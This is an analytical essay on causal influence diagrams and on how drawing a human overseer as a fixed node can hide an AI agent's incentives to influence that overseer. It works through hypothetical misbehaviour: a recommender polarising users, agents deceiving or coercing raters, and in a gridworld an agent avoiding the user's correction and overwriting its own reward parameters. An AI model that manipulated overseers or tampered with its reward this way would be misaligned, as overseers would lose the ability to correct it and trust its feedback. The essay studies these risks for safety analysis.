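# Modeling human overseers as fixed nodes in causal analyses of AI incentives

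## How a causal diagram yields a verdict about incentives

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem, in which nodes stand for the things that bear on the decision and arrows stand for causal influence between them. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1980s to help people choose well. AI safety researchers instead start from whatever earns an AI agent its reward, and use the diagram to work out which parts of the world the agent could gain by influencing. An especially important part is the agent's overseer, the human who rates, corrects, instructs or can shut down the agent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that an advanced AI system would try to manipulate its overseer to obtain reward, and *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) restates that worry as a property of a graph. If the graph lacks the property, the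 agent has nothing to gain through the overseer, but this conclusion is only as reliable as the diagram's representation of the human.

One example is a system that recommends posts to a user and earns reward for clicks. Some posts get clicks because they suit the user's current interests. But posts also influence the user's opinions, which affect what he clicks on later. If an emotional user is easier to predict, as may be the case, the recommender could raise its click rate by showing posts that stir strong emotions. The designers want content that fits the user's interests, not polarising content that makes him more predictable, but rewarding clicks encourages both. The user is an overseer in a limited sense, since his clicks serve as ratings.

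### Nodes and arrows

A CID has three types of node. The decision node is what the agent chooses, here the posts. The utility node is what the agent maximises, here the clicks. The rest are chance nodes (later papers call them "structure nodes"). The recommender diagram has three chance nodes: the user's original opinions, the recommender's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after the posts influence them.

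An arrow from one node to another means that intervening to change the first could change the second, but not the reverse. Arrows run from the posts to the influenced opinions and the clicks, from the influenced opinions to the clicks, and from the original opinions to the influenced opinions and the recommender's model of the user. Arrows into a decision node, often dotted, are information links, which show what the agent can observe when it chooses. The recommender has one, from its model of the user.

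The arrows cannot form a loop, so the user's opinions need two nodes, one for before the posts and one for after. The first is exogenous, meaning that no directed path (a trail that follows the arrows forward) runs to it from the decision. That choice is clearly right here, because nothing the recommender shows today can change what the user thought yesterday. An overseer's variable is called a fixed node when an analyst draws it this way, as something the agent's decision cannot affect.

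A diagram can also represent a human as a second decision-maker with their own utility, which makes it a multi-agent influence diagram. The rest of this section needs only diagrams with one decision.

### From a graph to a model

The graph shows what can affect what, but not how or by how much. To compute anything, an analyst needs a structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim"), which adds functions and random noise to a CID. Every node except the decision gets a noise variable, which stands for everything the diagram leaves out, and a function that determines the node's value from its parents and its noise. The model also includes a probability distribution over the noise variables, which are independent of one another and are the model's only source of randomness.

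Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a smaller version of the recommender, in which the decision $D$ is to show either political or apolitical posts, $O$ is the user's opinion and $U$ is the clicks. The two functions then look like this:

$$O = f^O(D, \varepsilon^O), \qquad U = f^U(D, O, \varepsilon^U)$$

The decision has no function until the agent supplies a policy, which takes what the agent observes (plus some noise of its own, if it randomises) and returns a choice. Once the policy is in place, the noise in the model determines every variable. An optimal policy maximises expected total utility.

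An intervention replaces a function with a constant. The intervention $do(D = d)$ sets the post to $d$ whatever the policy would have chosen, and $O_d$ is the opinion the user would then have. The noise does not change, so $O_d$ describes the same user on the same day, after a different post.

The definition of an incentive needs one more step, a counterfactual inside a counterfactual. Suppose the policy shows political posts, and take $d$ to be an apolitical one. Then compute as follows:

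1. Hold the noise fixed, run the model with the apolitical post, and write down the opinion that results. This is $O_d$.
2. Go back to the political post that the policy in fact shows.
3. Work out the clicks from that political post together with the opinion from step 1.

The result is $U_{O_d}$, the clicks the recommender would have got if only the user's opinion had responded to a different post. The model gives $U_{O_d}$ a definite value, even though no experiment could create this situation directly, since a user cannot see one post and form the opinion that a different post would have produced. The difference between $U_{O_d}$ and the ordinary $U$ is the part of the post's effect that passes through the user's opinion. Statisticians call this difference a natural indirect effect.

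### The instrumental control incentive

Now let $X$ be any variable, $\mathcal{U}$ the agent's total utility, $\pi^*$ an optimal policy and $z$ what the agent observes when it decides. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}(\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid z) \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}(\mathcal{U} \mid z).$$

The formula omits some quantifiers that an earlier version of the work, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), states explicitly. For every optimal policy, the two sides must differ for some observation that occurs with positive probability and some alternative decision $d$. So there is no incentive if even one optimal policy gets the same expected utility with or without the effect through $X$.

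*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, gives a less formal explanation, which supposes that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through $X$, and the other influences it in every other way. If the first copy affects the agent's utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on $X$. For the recommender, the first copy is a post that can influence the user's opinions but that nobody clicks on, and the incentive exists if the choice of that post would affect the number of clicks.

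The condition is an inequality with no direction, so it holds whether the effect through $X$ raises or lowers the agent's utility. An agent may accept a harmful effect through $X$ because the decision that causes it is still the best one available overall. For example, a recommender whose most clickable posts slowly bore the user has an instrumental control incentive on the user's boredom, in the sense that it would do better if it could control the boredom separately. "Incentive" therefore has a slightly broader meaning here than in ordinary speech, where it usually suggests that the agent benefits from its effect on $X$.

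The definition is narrower in another respect. It excludes side effects, meaning influences the agent has on a variable without gaining anything through it. For example, every optimal recommender might push its users' voting habits in the same direction, but there is no incentive on voting if voting doesn't affect clicks. Carey and colleagues also warn that variables can be proxies for one another, in which case an incentive on one can produce the same decisions as an incentive on the other. Showing that the agent has no incentive on "opinions" is therefore little reassurance if it still has one on "mood" and the two move together.

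Two related concepts are easy to confuse with this one. A variable has value of control if the agent would do better if it could set that variable, whether or not its decision can affect it. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would do better if it could make its opponent resign, even when it has no means of doing so. A response incentive exists when every optimal policy must change its decision in response to some change in the variable, as one would hope for with a shutdown button.

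### The path criterion

CIDs are attractive because they often let an analyst do without the true functions, which nobody knows for a real user. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that a graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through or ends at $X$. "Admits" means that at least one SCIM with that graph contains the incentive.

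In the recommender's diagram, arrows lead from the posts to the influenced opinions and on to the clicks, so both of those nodes admit an instrumental control incentive. The clicks do so trivially, since the recommender maximises them. The original opinions and the recommender's model of the user also lead to the clicks, but they don't admit the incentive because no arrow leads to them from the posts. All four nodes can still have value of control.

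The soundness half of the theorem lets an analyst rule out an incentive. If the graph has no path from the decision through $X$ to utility, no model with that graph has the incentive. The proof has two cases, because either no path leads from the decision to $X$ or no path leads from $X$ to utility. In the first case, $X$ takes the same value whatever the agent decides, for every setting of the noise, so $X_d$ equals $X$ and replacing one with the other changes nothing. In the second case, $X_d$ may differ from $X$, but the difference does not affect utility. Either way, the two sides of the inequality are equal.

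The argument holds for any policy, optimal or not, because it depends entirely on the missing link. A clumsy agent gains as little through $X$ as a perfect one, so nobody can defend a mistaken verdict by pointing to the agent's limits or refute a correct one by imagining a more capable agent.

The criterion is also complete, meaning that if the path exists, some model with that graph has the incentive. The proof builds such a model, in which every variable is 0 or 1. Along the path from the decision through $X$ to utility, each variable copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is 0. Utility therefore equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which yields a utility of 1. If $X$ alone had responded to a choice of 0, then $X$ and every variable after it on the path, including utility, would have been 0. Since this changes utility, there is an incentive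 on $X$.

For the recommender, this amounts to a user who believes whatever the last post told him to believe and clicks if and only if he holds one particular opinion. The graph still has a direct arrow from posts to clicks, but in this model posts affect clicks only through the user's opinion. Such a user is unrealistic, but the proof only has to show that he is consistent with the graph. It follows that no other test based on the graph alone could rule out an incentive where this one fails to.

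### What a missing arrow asserts

The same recommender graph also fits a model with no incentive on opinions. In this model, the user's clicks depend only on the post and on chance. The graph can still include an arrow from opinions to clicks, because an arrow means only that the function may use that input. The graph alone therefore doesn't determine whether the recommender gains by changing people's minds.

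When the path is missing, an analyst can therefore conclude that an optimal agent has no instrumental control incentive on the variable in any model with that graph (a no-incentive verdict). When the path is present, the analyst can conclude only that an incentive is possible. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper that worked with value of control, lists as a limitation that graphical criteria can overestimate incentives, because a graph may permit an incentive that the actual probabilities do not produce.

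This may not be a serious concern. The same authors cite a 1995 result by Christopher Meek, which shows that variables connected in a causal graph are dependent under nearly every probability distribution on that graph. Exact independence requires a coincidence. They think the result could probably be adapted to incentives. If so, a path in the diagram would nearly always come with an incentive of some size. That incentive could still be negligible, and the graph shows neither how large it is nor how it ranks against others, so finding a path is a starting point for investigation.

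The no-incentive verdict is the one people want to rely on, and it depends entirely on which arrows are missing from the diagram. Leaving out an arrow asserts that one variable has no direct influence on another under any circumstances the model covers, whereas drawing it only allows for that influence. Any model that fits the sparser graph therefore also fits the denser one, with a function that ignores the extra input. Because adding an arrow can create a directed path but never remove one, an analyst who draws too many arrows will raise some false alarms about incentives, while an analyst who leaves out a real one can wrongly conclude that there is no incentive.

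Such assertions can be wrong in ways that ordinary data will not expose. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams of a situation in which $X$ affects utility, one with an arrow from $X$ to utility and one without. The two diagrams give the same probabilities for every variable under every policy the agent might follow, and both count as causal under an older, weaker standard from the influence diagram literature. Only the diagram with the arrow gives the right answer about the incentive.

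This could happen with the recommender if a post settled the user's opinion completely, so that anyone who knew the post knew the opinion. None of the company's logs would then show whether a click came from the changed opinion or directly from the post. An analyst could delete the arrow from opinions to clicks, predict the click rate of every possible policy without error, and still wrongly conclude that the recommender gains nothing through the user's opinions. To catch the mistake, someone would have to change the opinion by some means other than the post and see whether the clicks changed.

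Other arrows are missing because nobody thought of the influence. The 2019 paper cites a demonstration on *Super Mario World* in which the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code. Any sensible diagram of that game would show the player's moves affecting Mario and the score, but not the program itself. An agent that found the sequence could in principle rewrite its own reward. Value of control overstates what an agent can do, but it is still useful for finding such omissions. If a variable is valuable to control and the diagram puts it beyond the agent's reach, it is worth checking whether an arrow is missing.

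Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst must already know the causal relationships, but they say that in incentive design these often follow directly from choices about the agent and its objective. This is a fair point about the link from $X$ to utility, which depends largely on what the designers chose to reward. They can look that up or change it, for example by giving the recommender a different objective. An engineer may also be able to tell whether the decision affects $X$ if $X$ is a sensor reading or a line in a database. But if $X$ is what a person believes, wants or will approve of tomorrow, the answer can't be found in a design document, and an analyst who leaves out the arrow from the decision to $X$ is making a claim about human psychology.

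The path test takes little work, so an analyst who is unsure of the diagram's structure can repeat it on several candidates, as the 2019 paper recommends. A no-incentive verdict that holds in all of them deserves more trust than one that holds in a single preferred diagram. The verdict still covers only the arrows that somebody thought to try. It also does not cover an agent with false beliefs, since, as the same paper notes, incentives often depend as much on what the agent believes as on how things are. A recommender that wrongly represents its users as persuadable may use its posts to try to persuade them, and a correct diagram of the users would not reveal this.

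## What is left out when the overseer is drawn as fixed

A causal diagram should represent an overseer as several variables: his preferences about what the agent does, his beliefs about what it has done, the rating, correction or instruction he produces from these, and the channel, such as a form or a database, that carries the result to the agent. An analyst can assume that the agent is unable to influence any one of these variables while leaving the rest open to its influence, so a diagram may treat the overseer's preferences as fixed but not his beliefs.

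### Four parts of the overseer

Let $P$ be the overseer's preferences, $B$ his beliefs about the agent's work, $F$ the feedback he gives and $R$ the feedback that reaches the agent. Leaving out the noise,

$$F = f(P, B), \qquad R = g(F),$$

and the agent's utility depends on $R$. The function $f$ is the overseer's response rule and $g$ is the channel. The agent's decision $D$ can enter this chain at four points.

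An arrow from $D$ to $P$ means that the agent can change what the overseer wants, whether innocently, through persuasion, or through manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) calls influence persuasion when the person knows about it and assents to it, and regards covertness as a likely prerequisite for manipulation. The arrow is the same for both because a causal diagram has no symbol for consent.

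An arrow from $D$ to $B$ means that the agent can change what the overseer believes. Carroll and colleagues summarise the usual definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. This can be done without lying, as when someone who wants to keep a traveller off a plane tells him about recent crashes that really happened. But honest work also changes the overseer's beliefs. An overseer could not rate work that had no effect on what he believed about it, and a program that chooses maths exercises would be useless if it left its students' beliefs unchanged. Almost every realistic diagram therefore needs some path from the agent to the overseer's beliefs, and that path alone does not show whether the agent is informing or deceiving him.

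An arrow from $D$ directly to $F$ means that the agent can change the feedback without changing the overseer's preferences or his opinion of the work. The response rule then has a third input, $F = f(P, B, D)$. Coercion acts through this arrow. Under the definition Carroll and colleagues use, a coercer leaves the victim's reasoning intact but removes every acceptable option except one. For example, a manager might think an agent's report is poor but approve it because the agent runs the payroll and has threatened to stop it. In a milder case, a chatbot's emojis put a rater in a good mood, and he gives an answer higher marks without thinking it is any better.

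An arrow from $D$ to $R$ bypasses the overseer. The agent alters the rating after the overseer has given it, for instance by overwriting a database entry, which is tampering in the narrowest sense. Feedback tampering is broader: it means influencing the human feedback that trains or updates a reward function so that the agent receives more reward. An agent can also do that by influencing the overseer's preferences or beliefs, or by threatening him.

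These parts are less distinct than their separate letters suggest. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person's preferences and beliefs may not separate cleanly, and that an AI system may represent the world without any such division. The system might then influence someone's mind without its planning looking like an attempt to do so. It is hard to know how finely to divide a real overseer, but even a rough division makes the analyst decide whether to fix each part, instead of fixing all of them at once.

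### Missing arrows, missing nodes and fixed rules

Suppose an analyst includes the overseer's preferences in the diagram but draws no arrow to them from the agent's decision. The path criterion then implies that the agent has no incentive to influence those preferences. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly argues that influencing a variable beyond the agent's reach cannot be an instrumental goal. But if a real agent could change the preferences and would get more reward by doing so, the conclusion that it has no incentive is false.

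How much this omission matters depends on how easily the overseer can be changed, whether by accident or on purpose. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) distinguishes manipulable states, where an agent can easily cause harm deliberately, from unstable states, where it can easily cause harm unintentionally. The paper compares this to protecting a software repository. Making users type out a delete command in full prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, while a secret password protects against both. The paper treats user preferences as a typical example of something that is safe from accidents but not from attack. The main danger to such preferences is an agent with an incentive to change them, and a diagram with no arrow from the agent's actions to the preferences leaves that incentive out.

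A missing node leaves the analyst with no verdict, rather than a false one, about the variable it would represent. Let $W$ be the agent's work, and suppose the analyst draws an arrow from $W$ straight to the feedback, so that $F = f(P, W)$. This natural way to draw a rating assumes that the overseer sees the work as it is. The path criterion then finds possible incentives on the work and on the feedback, both of which the designers want. It finds nothing about the overseer's beliefs, and so nothing about deception, because no node represents those beliefs.

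The effect of leaving out the overseer's beliefs depends on the remaining arrows. If the diagram also has a direct arrow from the decision to the feedback, that arrow can account for the beliefs' effect, and the model can still predict the ratings correctly. Without that arrow, the beliefs become part of the feedback's noise term. The decision cannot affect this term, so the analyst has implicitly treated the beliefs as fixed.

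A diagram can also have every node and arrow it needs and still hold the response rule $f$ constant. Carroll and colleagues mention that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because human raters approve of this style. A rater who finds this out may start to mark down confident answers, while another may get so used to weak answers that he lets them pass. In both cases the rating of the same answer changes, which a fixed response rule does not allow. The diagram shows that the agent influences the human, but it can overstate what the agent gains from a trick the human will see through, or understate what it gains by gradually lowering his standards.

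### Deleting arrows removes incentives and never adds them

Drawing part of the overseer as fixed amounts to deleting the arrows through which the agent would reach it, and the effect on the verdict always goes in one direction. Let $G$ be a diagram with one decision, and let $G'$ be the same diagram with some arrows deleted. Every directed path in $G'$ is also a path in $G$. So if $I(G)$ is the set of variables that admit an instrumental control incentive under the path criterion, then

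$$I(G') \subseteq I(G).$$

An analyst who deletes arrows can shorten the list of possible incentives but can't lengthen it.

The deletion can also change the result for variables the analyst didn't mean to affect. Suppose the recommender's posts set the emotional tone of the user's feed, the tone affects his opinions, and his opinions affect his clicks. If the analyst deletes the arrow from tone to opinions, and no other arrow leads from tone to clicks, the tone no longer has a path to utility. Under the analysis, the recommender then has no incentive to control either the tone or the opinions, even though it still controls the tone as much as before.

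This result is about the incentives that a graph admits. In a particular model, removing one influence can create an incentive elsewhere. For example, a user might, once polarised, click on everything regardless of when his notifications arrive. A recommender that can polarise him gains nothing from timing notifications, but one that can't may gain a good deal. This is consistent with the result because the timing was already on a path to utility in the fuller diagram, so it was already a possible incentive there.

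The result doesn't hold for every kind of incentive. A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding, and Everitt and colleagues' graphical test for this depends on what else the agent observes. In one of their examples, a university uses a system to predict applicants' grades. If the system observes an applicant's high school, it gains nothing from observing race as well, because race affects grades in their diagram only through the school. If the university deletes the information link from high school, race gains value of information. Deleting an arrow can therefore add this kind of incentive, though it cannot add a control incentive.

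### A recommender with two posts

A small invented example, with made-up numbers, shows how the omissions differ. A recommender shows a moderate user two posts and maximises the expected number of clicks. It chooses whether the first post is neutral or polarising. The user clicks on a neutral first post with probability 0.5 and on a polarising one with probability 0.4. A polarising first post makes him polarised with probability 0.5, and a neutral one never does. The second post is always the same. A moderate user clicks on it with probability 0.5, and a polarised user with probability 0.9.

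If the analyst draws the user's opinion as a fixed node, the user stays moderate whatever he sees. A neutral post then yields 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 clicks and a polarising post yields 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The analyst concludes that the recommender will show the neutral post and has no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

We now add the arrow from the first post to the opinion. After a polarising post, the chance of a second click is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, which brings the total to 1.1. A neutral post still yields 1.0, so the recommender chooses the polarising post. To check for a control incentive, we keep the polarising post but give the user the opinion he would have had after a neutral one. The total falls from 1.1 to 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the recommender has a control incentive on opinion. Compared with a neutral post, the polarising post gets 0.1 fewer clicks directly but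 gains 0.2 through the user's opinion.

Finally, suppose the analyst leaves out the opinion and draws an arrow directly from the first post to the second click. The chance of a second click is still 0.5 after a neutral post and 0.7 after a polarising one, and the recommender still polarises. But the diagram now has control incentives only on clicks, which is what the designers asked for.

| How the analyst draws the opinion | Clicks if neutral first | Clicks if polarising first | Better choice | Control incentive on opinion |
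|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.0 | 0.9 | Neutral | None |
| Open to influence | 1.0 | 1.1 | Polarising | Yes |
| Merged into clicks | 1.0 | 1.1 | Polarising | No node for it |

If the company tries both posts on enough users, click data can expose the mistake of the analyst who fixed the opinion, because he will expect 0.9 clicks from the polarising post and see 1.1. The data won't expose the mistake of the analyst who merged the opinion into the clicks, whose predictions will all be correct. The first analyst may also try to correct his diagram by adding an arrow from the first post to the second click while leaving the opinion fixed. His predictions will then be right, but he will still wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence opinion.

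The incentive also disappears if the diagram stops after the first post. The neutral post scores higher, 0.5 to 0.4, and the user's opinion affects nothing that earns reward. This analysis is correct for a recommender that maximises only the next click, but for one that maximises a year of clicks, the diagram omits most of the relevant nodes. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about addiction, which a recommender can't produce in a single step but might produce over many.

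### Mechanism nodes in causal games

In every version of the example, a polarised user clicks on the second post with probability 0.9, regardless of how the recommender usually behaves. Suppose instead that users learn that the recommender always opens with a polarising post, and become wary. If the click rate of polarised users falls below 0.7, the polarising post yields fewer than 1.0 clicks in total and the neutral post becomes the better choice. The users would be responding to the recommender's whole policy, not just to a single post, and an ordinary CID has no node for a policy.

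*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes causal games, which are multi-agent influence diagrams whose arrows have a causal meaning. Each variable has an extra parent, called a mechanism node, that represents how the variable gets its value. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, and the mechanism of any other variable is the set of parameters that fixes its probabilities. Arrows can run into a decision rule from other mechanisms, including other agents' decision rules, because an agent usually chooses its rule in light of them. These arrows may form loops, since each agent's best rule can depend on the other's. A "rationality relation" specifies which rules an agent might choose in each situation, for example only those that are best responses.

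Their running example is a hiring game between a worker and a firm. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. The firm's automated hiring system has data on his education but not his temperament. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs him 1 if he is hard-working and 2 if he is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university, and the system would reject anyone who did.

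If a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the firm learns of this before it sets its hiring rule, it can no longer infer temperament from a degree. Its best rule is then to hire everyone, and Hammond and colleagues calculate an average worker payoff of 4.25. If the hiring system instead keeps its old rule, half the workers pay for a degree and are rejected for having one, and the average under the same payoffs is 1.75. Hammond and colleagues call the first case a pre-policy intervention and the second a post-policy intervention, which is the only kind a fixed response rule can represent.

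Adaptation can also make things worse. In one simplified model of British home insurance, a regulator bans firms from charging existing customers more than new ones. The firms respond by raising prices, and the average customer ends up about £29 worse off.

In a causal game, a human overseer's response rule can depend on the agent's decision rule only if the analyst draws the overseer's feedback as a decision node. Arrows between mechanisms lead only into decision rules, so the parameters of a chance node have no parents. Drawing the feedback as a chance node therefore fixes the response rule, however many arrows the analyst adds from the agent to the human's beliefs. An overseer who chooses whether to shut an agent down is an obvious candidate for a decision node.

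In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test for which kind of node is right. They observe that analysts often assume a causal model without much justification, and that humans can be almost perfect agents in some contexts and as easy to manipulate as tools in others. Under their test, a system counts as an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. For example, a mouse must choose between left and right, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse learns of this, it changes its policy, so it counts as an agent. A thermostat does not adapt when someone alters the heater to cool the room, so it is not an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with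 its design process does count as one.

The same test could work on an overseer. Someone could change the consequences of his ratings, tell him about the change, and see whether he rates differently. A contractor who ticks boxes according to a written guideline may carry on as before, while the company that wrote the guideline would probably revise it. In that case the decision node should stand for the contractor and the company together. The length of the interaction matters too. In a repeated setting, Kenton and colleagues count a change as a change to the mechanism if it lasts through every round, so that the system has time to learn from it. A fixed response rule may be a fair approximation for a person who rates answers for one afternoon, but a poor one for a person who works with the same agent for a year.

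The overseer may also notice some changes and miss others. Hammond and colleagues assumed that either every agent knows of an intervention when it chooses its rule or none does. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) drop this assumption and let each agent respond to the interventions it can see. For example, a user might know that a company has updated its chatbot but not that the new version flatters him.

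Mishra and colleagues also prove that four operations are enough to build any intervention in a causal game: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. An analyst who simplifies the overseer uses the same operations. Drawing the overseer as a fixed node fixes a variable, and assuming a fixed response rule fixes a mechanism. Merging the user's opinion into his clicks takes two steps. The analyst removes the opinion along with its arrows, then gives the second click new probabilities that depend directly on the first post. The simplified diagram gives the right answer for a world in which somebody has actually made those changes to the overseer.

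Mechanism nodes let an analyst represent an overseer who adapts, but they were introduced without a path test for the agent's incentives towards him. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2023 that existing work on incentives covered only a single agent making a single decision, and they left the extension to games for later research. Giving the overseer a decision node also requires assumptions about what he wants, what he can observe and how well he reasons, which the path test does not need. He needn't reason perfectly, since a rationality relation can also describe someone who settles for a rule close to the best, but the analyst still has to specify how close.

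## Feedback tampering when the user's true preferences are a fixed node

Drawing an overseer's preferences as a fixed node is sometimes correct. If an agent's task is to do what its user wanted on the day he switched it on, nothing the agent does later can change the task. But the user still has to communicate what he wanted, and the agent may be able to influence what he communicates. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* models this situation for both an agent that maximises whatever reward it receives and an agent that tries to satisfy the user's original preferences.

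### A reward function the agent can change

The model divides time into steps. At step $t$ the world is in a state $S_t$ and the agent takes an action $A_t$, which helps determine the next state. How much reward a state yields depends on a reward parameter, a variable that determines which reward function applies. The intended parameter $\Theta_*$ expresses what the user wants, while the implemented parameter $\Theta_t$ fixes what the agent actually earns at step $t$. The observed reward $R_t$ and the intended reward $R^*_t$ are therefore

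$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t), \qquad R^*_t = R(S_t; \Theta_*).$$

The implemented parameter can change between steps, with probabilities

$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t).$$

The intended parameter appears in this expression because the user may notice that the reward function is wrong and correct it to fit what he wants. The action appears because the agent can also affect the reward function, for example by editing the code, influencing the user's feedback, or avoiding him so that he never corrects it. The intended parameter is a fixed node because nothing in the model affects it.

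An agent that seeks a correction from its user and an agent that rewrites its own code both act through the arrow from the action to the implemented parameter, so the arrows alone cannot distinguish them. The model therefore adds a set of conditions under which the user expects the implemented reward function to end up matching the intended one. These typically require the agent not to change the code or interfere with the feedback. The agent tampers if it influences the reward function by making one of the conditions fail.

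A standard reinforcement learning agent chooses its actions to maximise its total observed reward. One path in its diagram runs from $A_1$ to $\Theta_2$ to $R_2$, so the agent may have an incentive to tamper with its reward function (the paper's Claim 1). It would gain nothing by tampering if, for instance, the implemented function already gave the maximum reward in every state. The designers would prefer the agent to earn its reward along the path from $A_1$ to $S_2$ to $R_2$, by changing the world in ways the user likes.

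The agent has no control incentive on the user's preferences, because no causal path leads from its actions to them. The preferences could still have value of control, since a user who wanted something easier would install a reward function that was easier to satisfy.

### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's example is a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from tile to tile and pushes objects around. The board holds one diamond and two rocks, and the user wants diamonds but not rocks in a goal area. The observed reward at each step is

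$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}),$$

where each parameter is either +1 or −1. The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent starts with them the wrong way round.

Two tiles stand for the implemented parameters, and the agent flips a parameter's sign by stepping on its tile. Another tile stands for the user, who sets both parameters to their intended values when the agent visits him. He assumes the agent won't bypass him and will stay off the parameter tiles. The table gives the reward per step once the agent has pushed everything that earns reward into the goal area.

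| What the agent does | Diamond parameter | Rock parameter | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user, keeps the initial settings | −1 | +1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Visits the user | +1 | −1 | One diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user, sets both parameters to +1 | +1 | +1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward flips the diamond parameter and then collects everything. It observes a reward of 1 + 2 = 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. The user is still better off with this agent than with one that avoids him and follows the faulty initial settings, which gives him −2. He gets what he wants only if the agent lets him correct the reward function, in which case the agent observes a reward of 1 instead of 3.

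Whether the agent has tampered depends on what the tiles represent. The paper accepts that someone who saw only the board and the payoffs might take the parameter tiles for ordinary puzzle switches and think the agent had found a clever solution. To identify tampering, an analyst first has to decide which part of the environment is the reward function and what the user takes for granted about it.

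The user on this board sets the same two values whatever the agent has done, so the agent can avoid him or overwrite his settings but can't persuade him to change them. In this example, the agent can interfere with only the last link in the chain from an overseer's preferences to the feedback the agent receives.

### Direct learning

Designers could try to isolate or encrypt the reward function, but the paper argues that such defences would probably fail against a sufficiently capable agent. It instead proposes objectives that give the agent no reason to tamper. In one proposal, the agent evaluates its plans with its current reward function. In another, it uses the reward function that a harmless policy would have led to. In a third, called direct learning, the agent aims at the intended reward itself.

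A direct learning agent tries to maximise $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, but it doesn't know the intended parameter $\Theta_*$ and never observes the reward. It starts with a prior probability for each thing the user might want and revises these probabilities using data $D_t$ from the user, such as ratings, commands, corrections or demonstrations. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, works this way. In this framework, also known as an assistance game, a person knows the goal and a robot has to infer it while helping.

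In the diagram for direct learning, the intended parameter has arrows to the rewards and to the user's data, and no arrow leads into it. The path criterion therefore immediately rules out any incentive to change the user's preferences. The data need more care, because the agent's action affects them and they inform its later actions. The path from $A_1$ to $D_2$ to $A_2$ to $S_3$ to $R_3$ means that an incentive to influence the data is possible. To work out what such an incentive could consist of, the paper makes three assumptions, each of which removes some arrows:

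- **Assumption 1′:** the data are private to the agent, so no arrow leads from the data to the state. This would fail if other people read the user's ratings and acted on them.
- **Assumption 2′:** the data contain no information about how the state will change, so no arrow leads from the intended parameter to the state. This would fail if the user's tastes also affected what the local shops stocked, because his ratings would then be a clue to what was on the shelves.
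- **Assumption 3′:** rewards do not depend on the data. This would fail if the agent earned a bonus for every good rating.

Under Assumptions 1′ and 3′, the data can affect reward only by changing the agent's decisions. Everitt and colleagues had earlier shown that if every path from a variable to utility passes through the agent's own decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative about something else. The agent is already free to take any action, so it needs the data only to find out which action is best. Assumption 2′ leaves the intended parameter as the only thing the agent could learn about. This gives the paper's Claim 4, that the only instrumental goal a direct learning agent may have for the user's data is to make them more informative about what the user wants. Similarly, a man who cares about his weight and not the reading gains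 nothing by turning back the dial on his scales.

The same conclusion follows from the arithmetic of belief. Suppose the agent is considering an action $a$ and uses one set of probabilities both to predict the data $d$ and to interpret them. Then, for each possible set of preferences $\theta$,

$$\sum_d P(d \mid a)\, P(\theta \mid d, a) = P(\theta).$$

Whatever the agent does, the average of the beliefs it might end up with equals its current belief. It can plan to become more certain about what the user wants, but not to shift its belief toward the user wanting something easy.

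On the rocks-and-diamonds board, a direct learning agent that knows it can trust the user's corrections visits him as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. If the board also had a data source that the agent knew to be unreliable, the agent would not change its beliefs based on that data.

Seeking more informative data can be harmful. The paper gives the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about his preferences. Claim 4 doesn't exclude this, because the user may reveal more under interrogation than he would otherwise. The agent might hold back if it thought the user would hate being interrogated, but that depends on how much weight its prior gives to this dislike compared with the value of learning his other preferences.

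### The likelihood that links preferences to feedback

To interpret the data, a direct learning agent needs a likelihood, $P(D_{t+1} \mid \Theta_*, S_t, A_t)$, which is the probability that a user with certain preferences would provide certain data in a given situation. Machine learning systems usually estimate such probabilities from examples, but they can't here because no example includes the user's true preferences. The designers therefore have to specify the likelihood themselves, which commits them to a response rule for the overseer as well as to fixed preferences.

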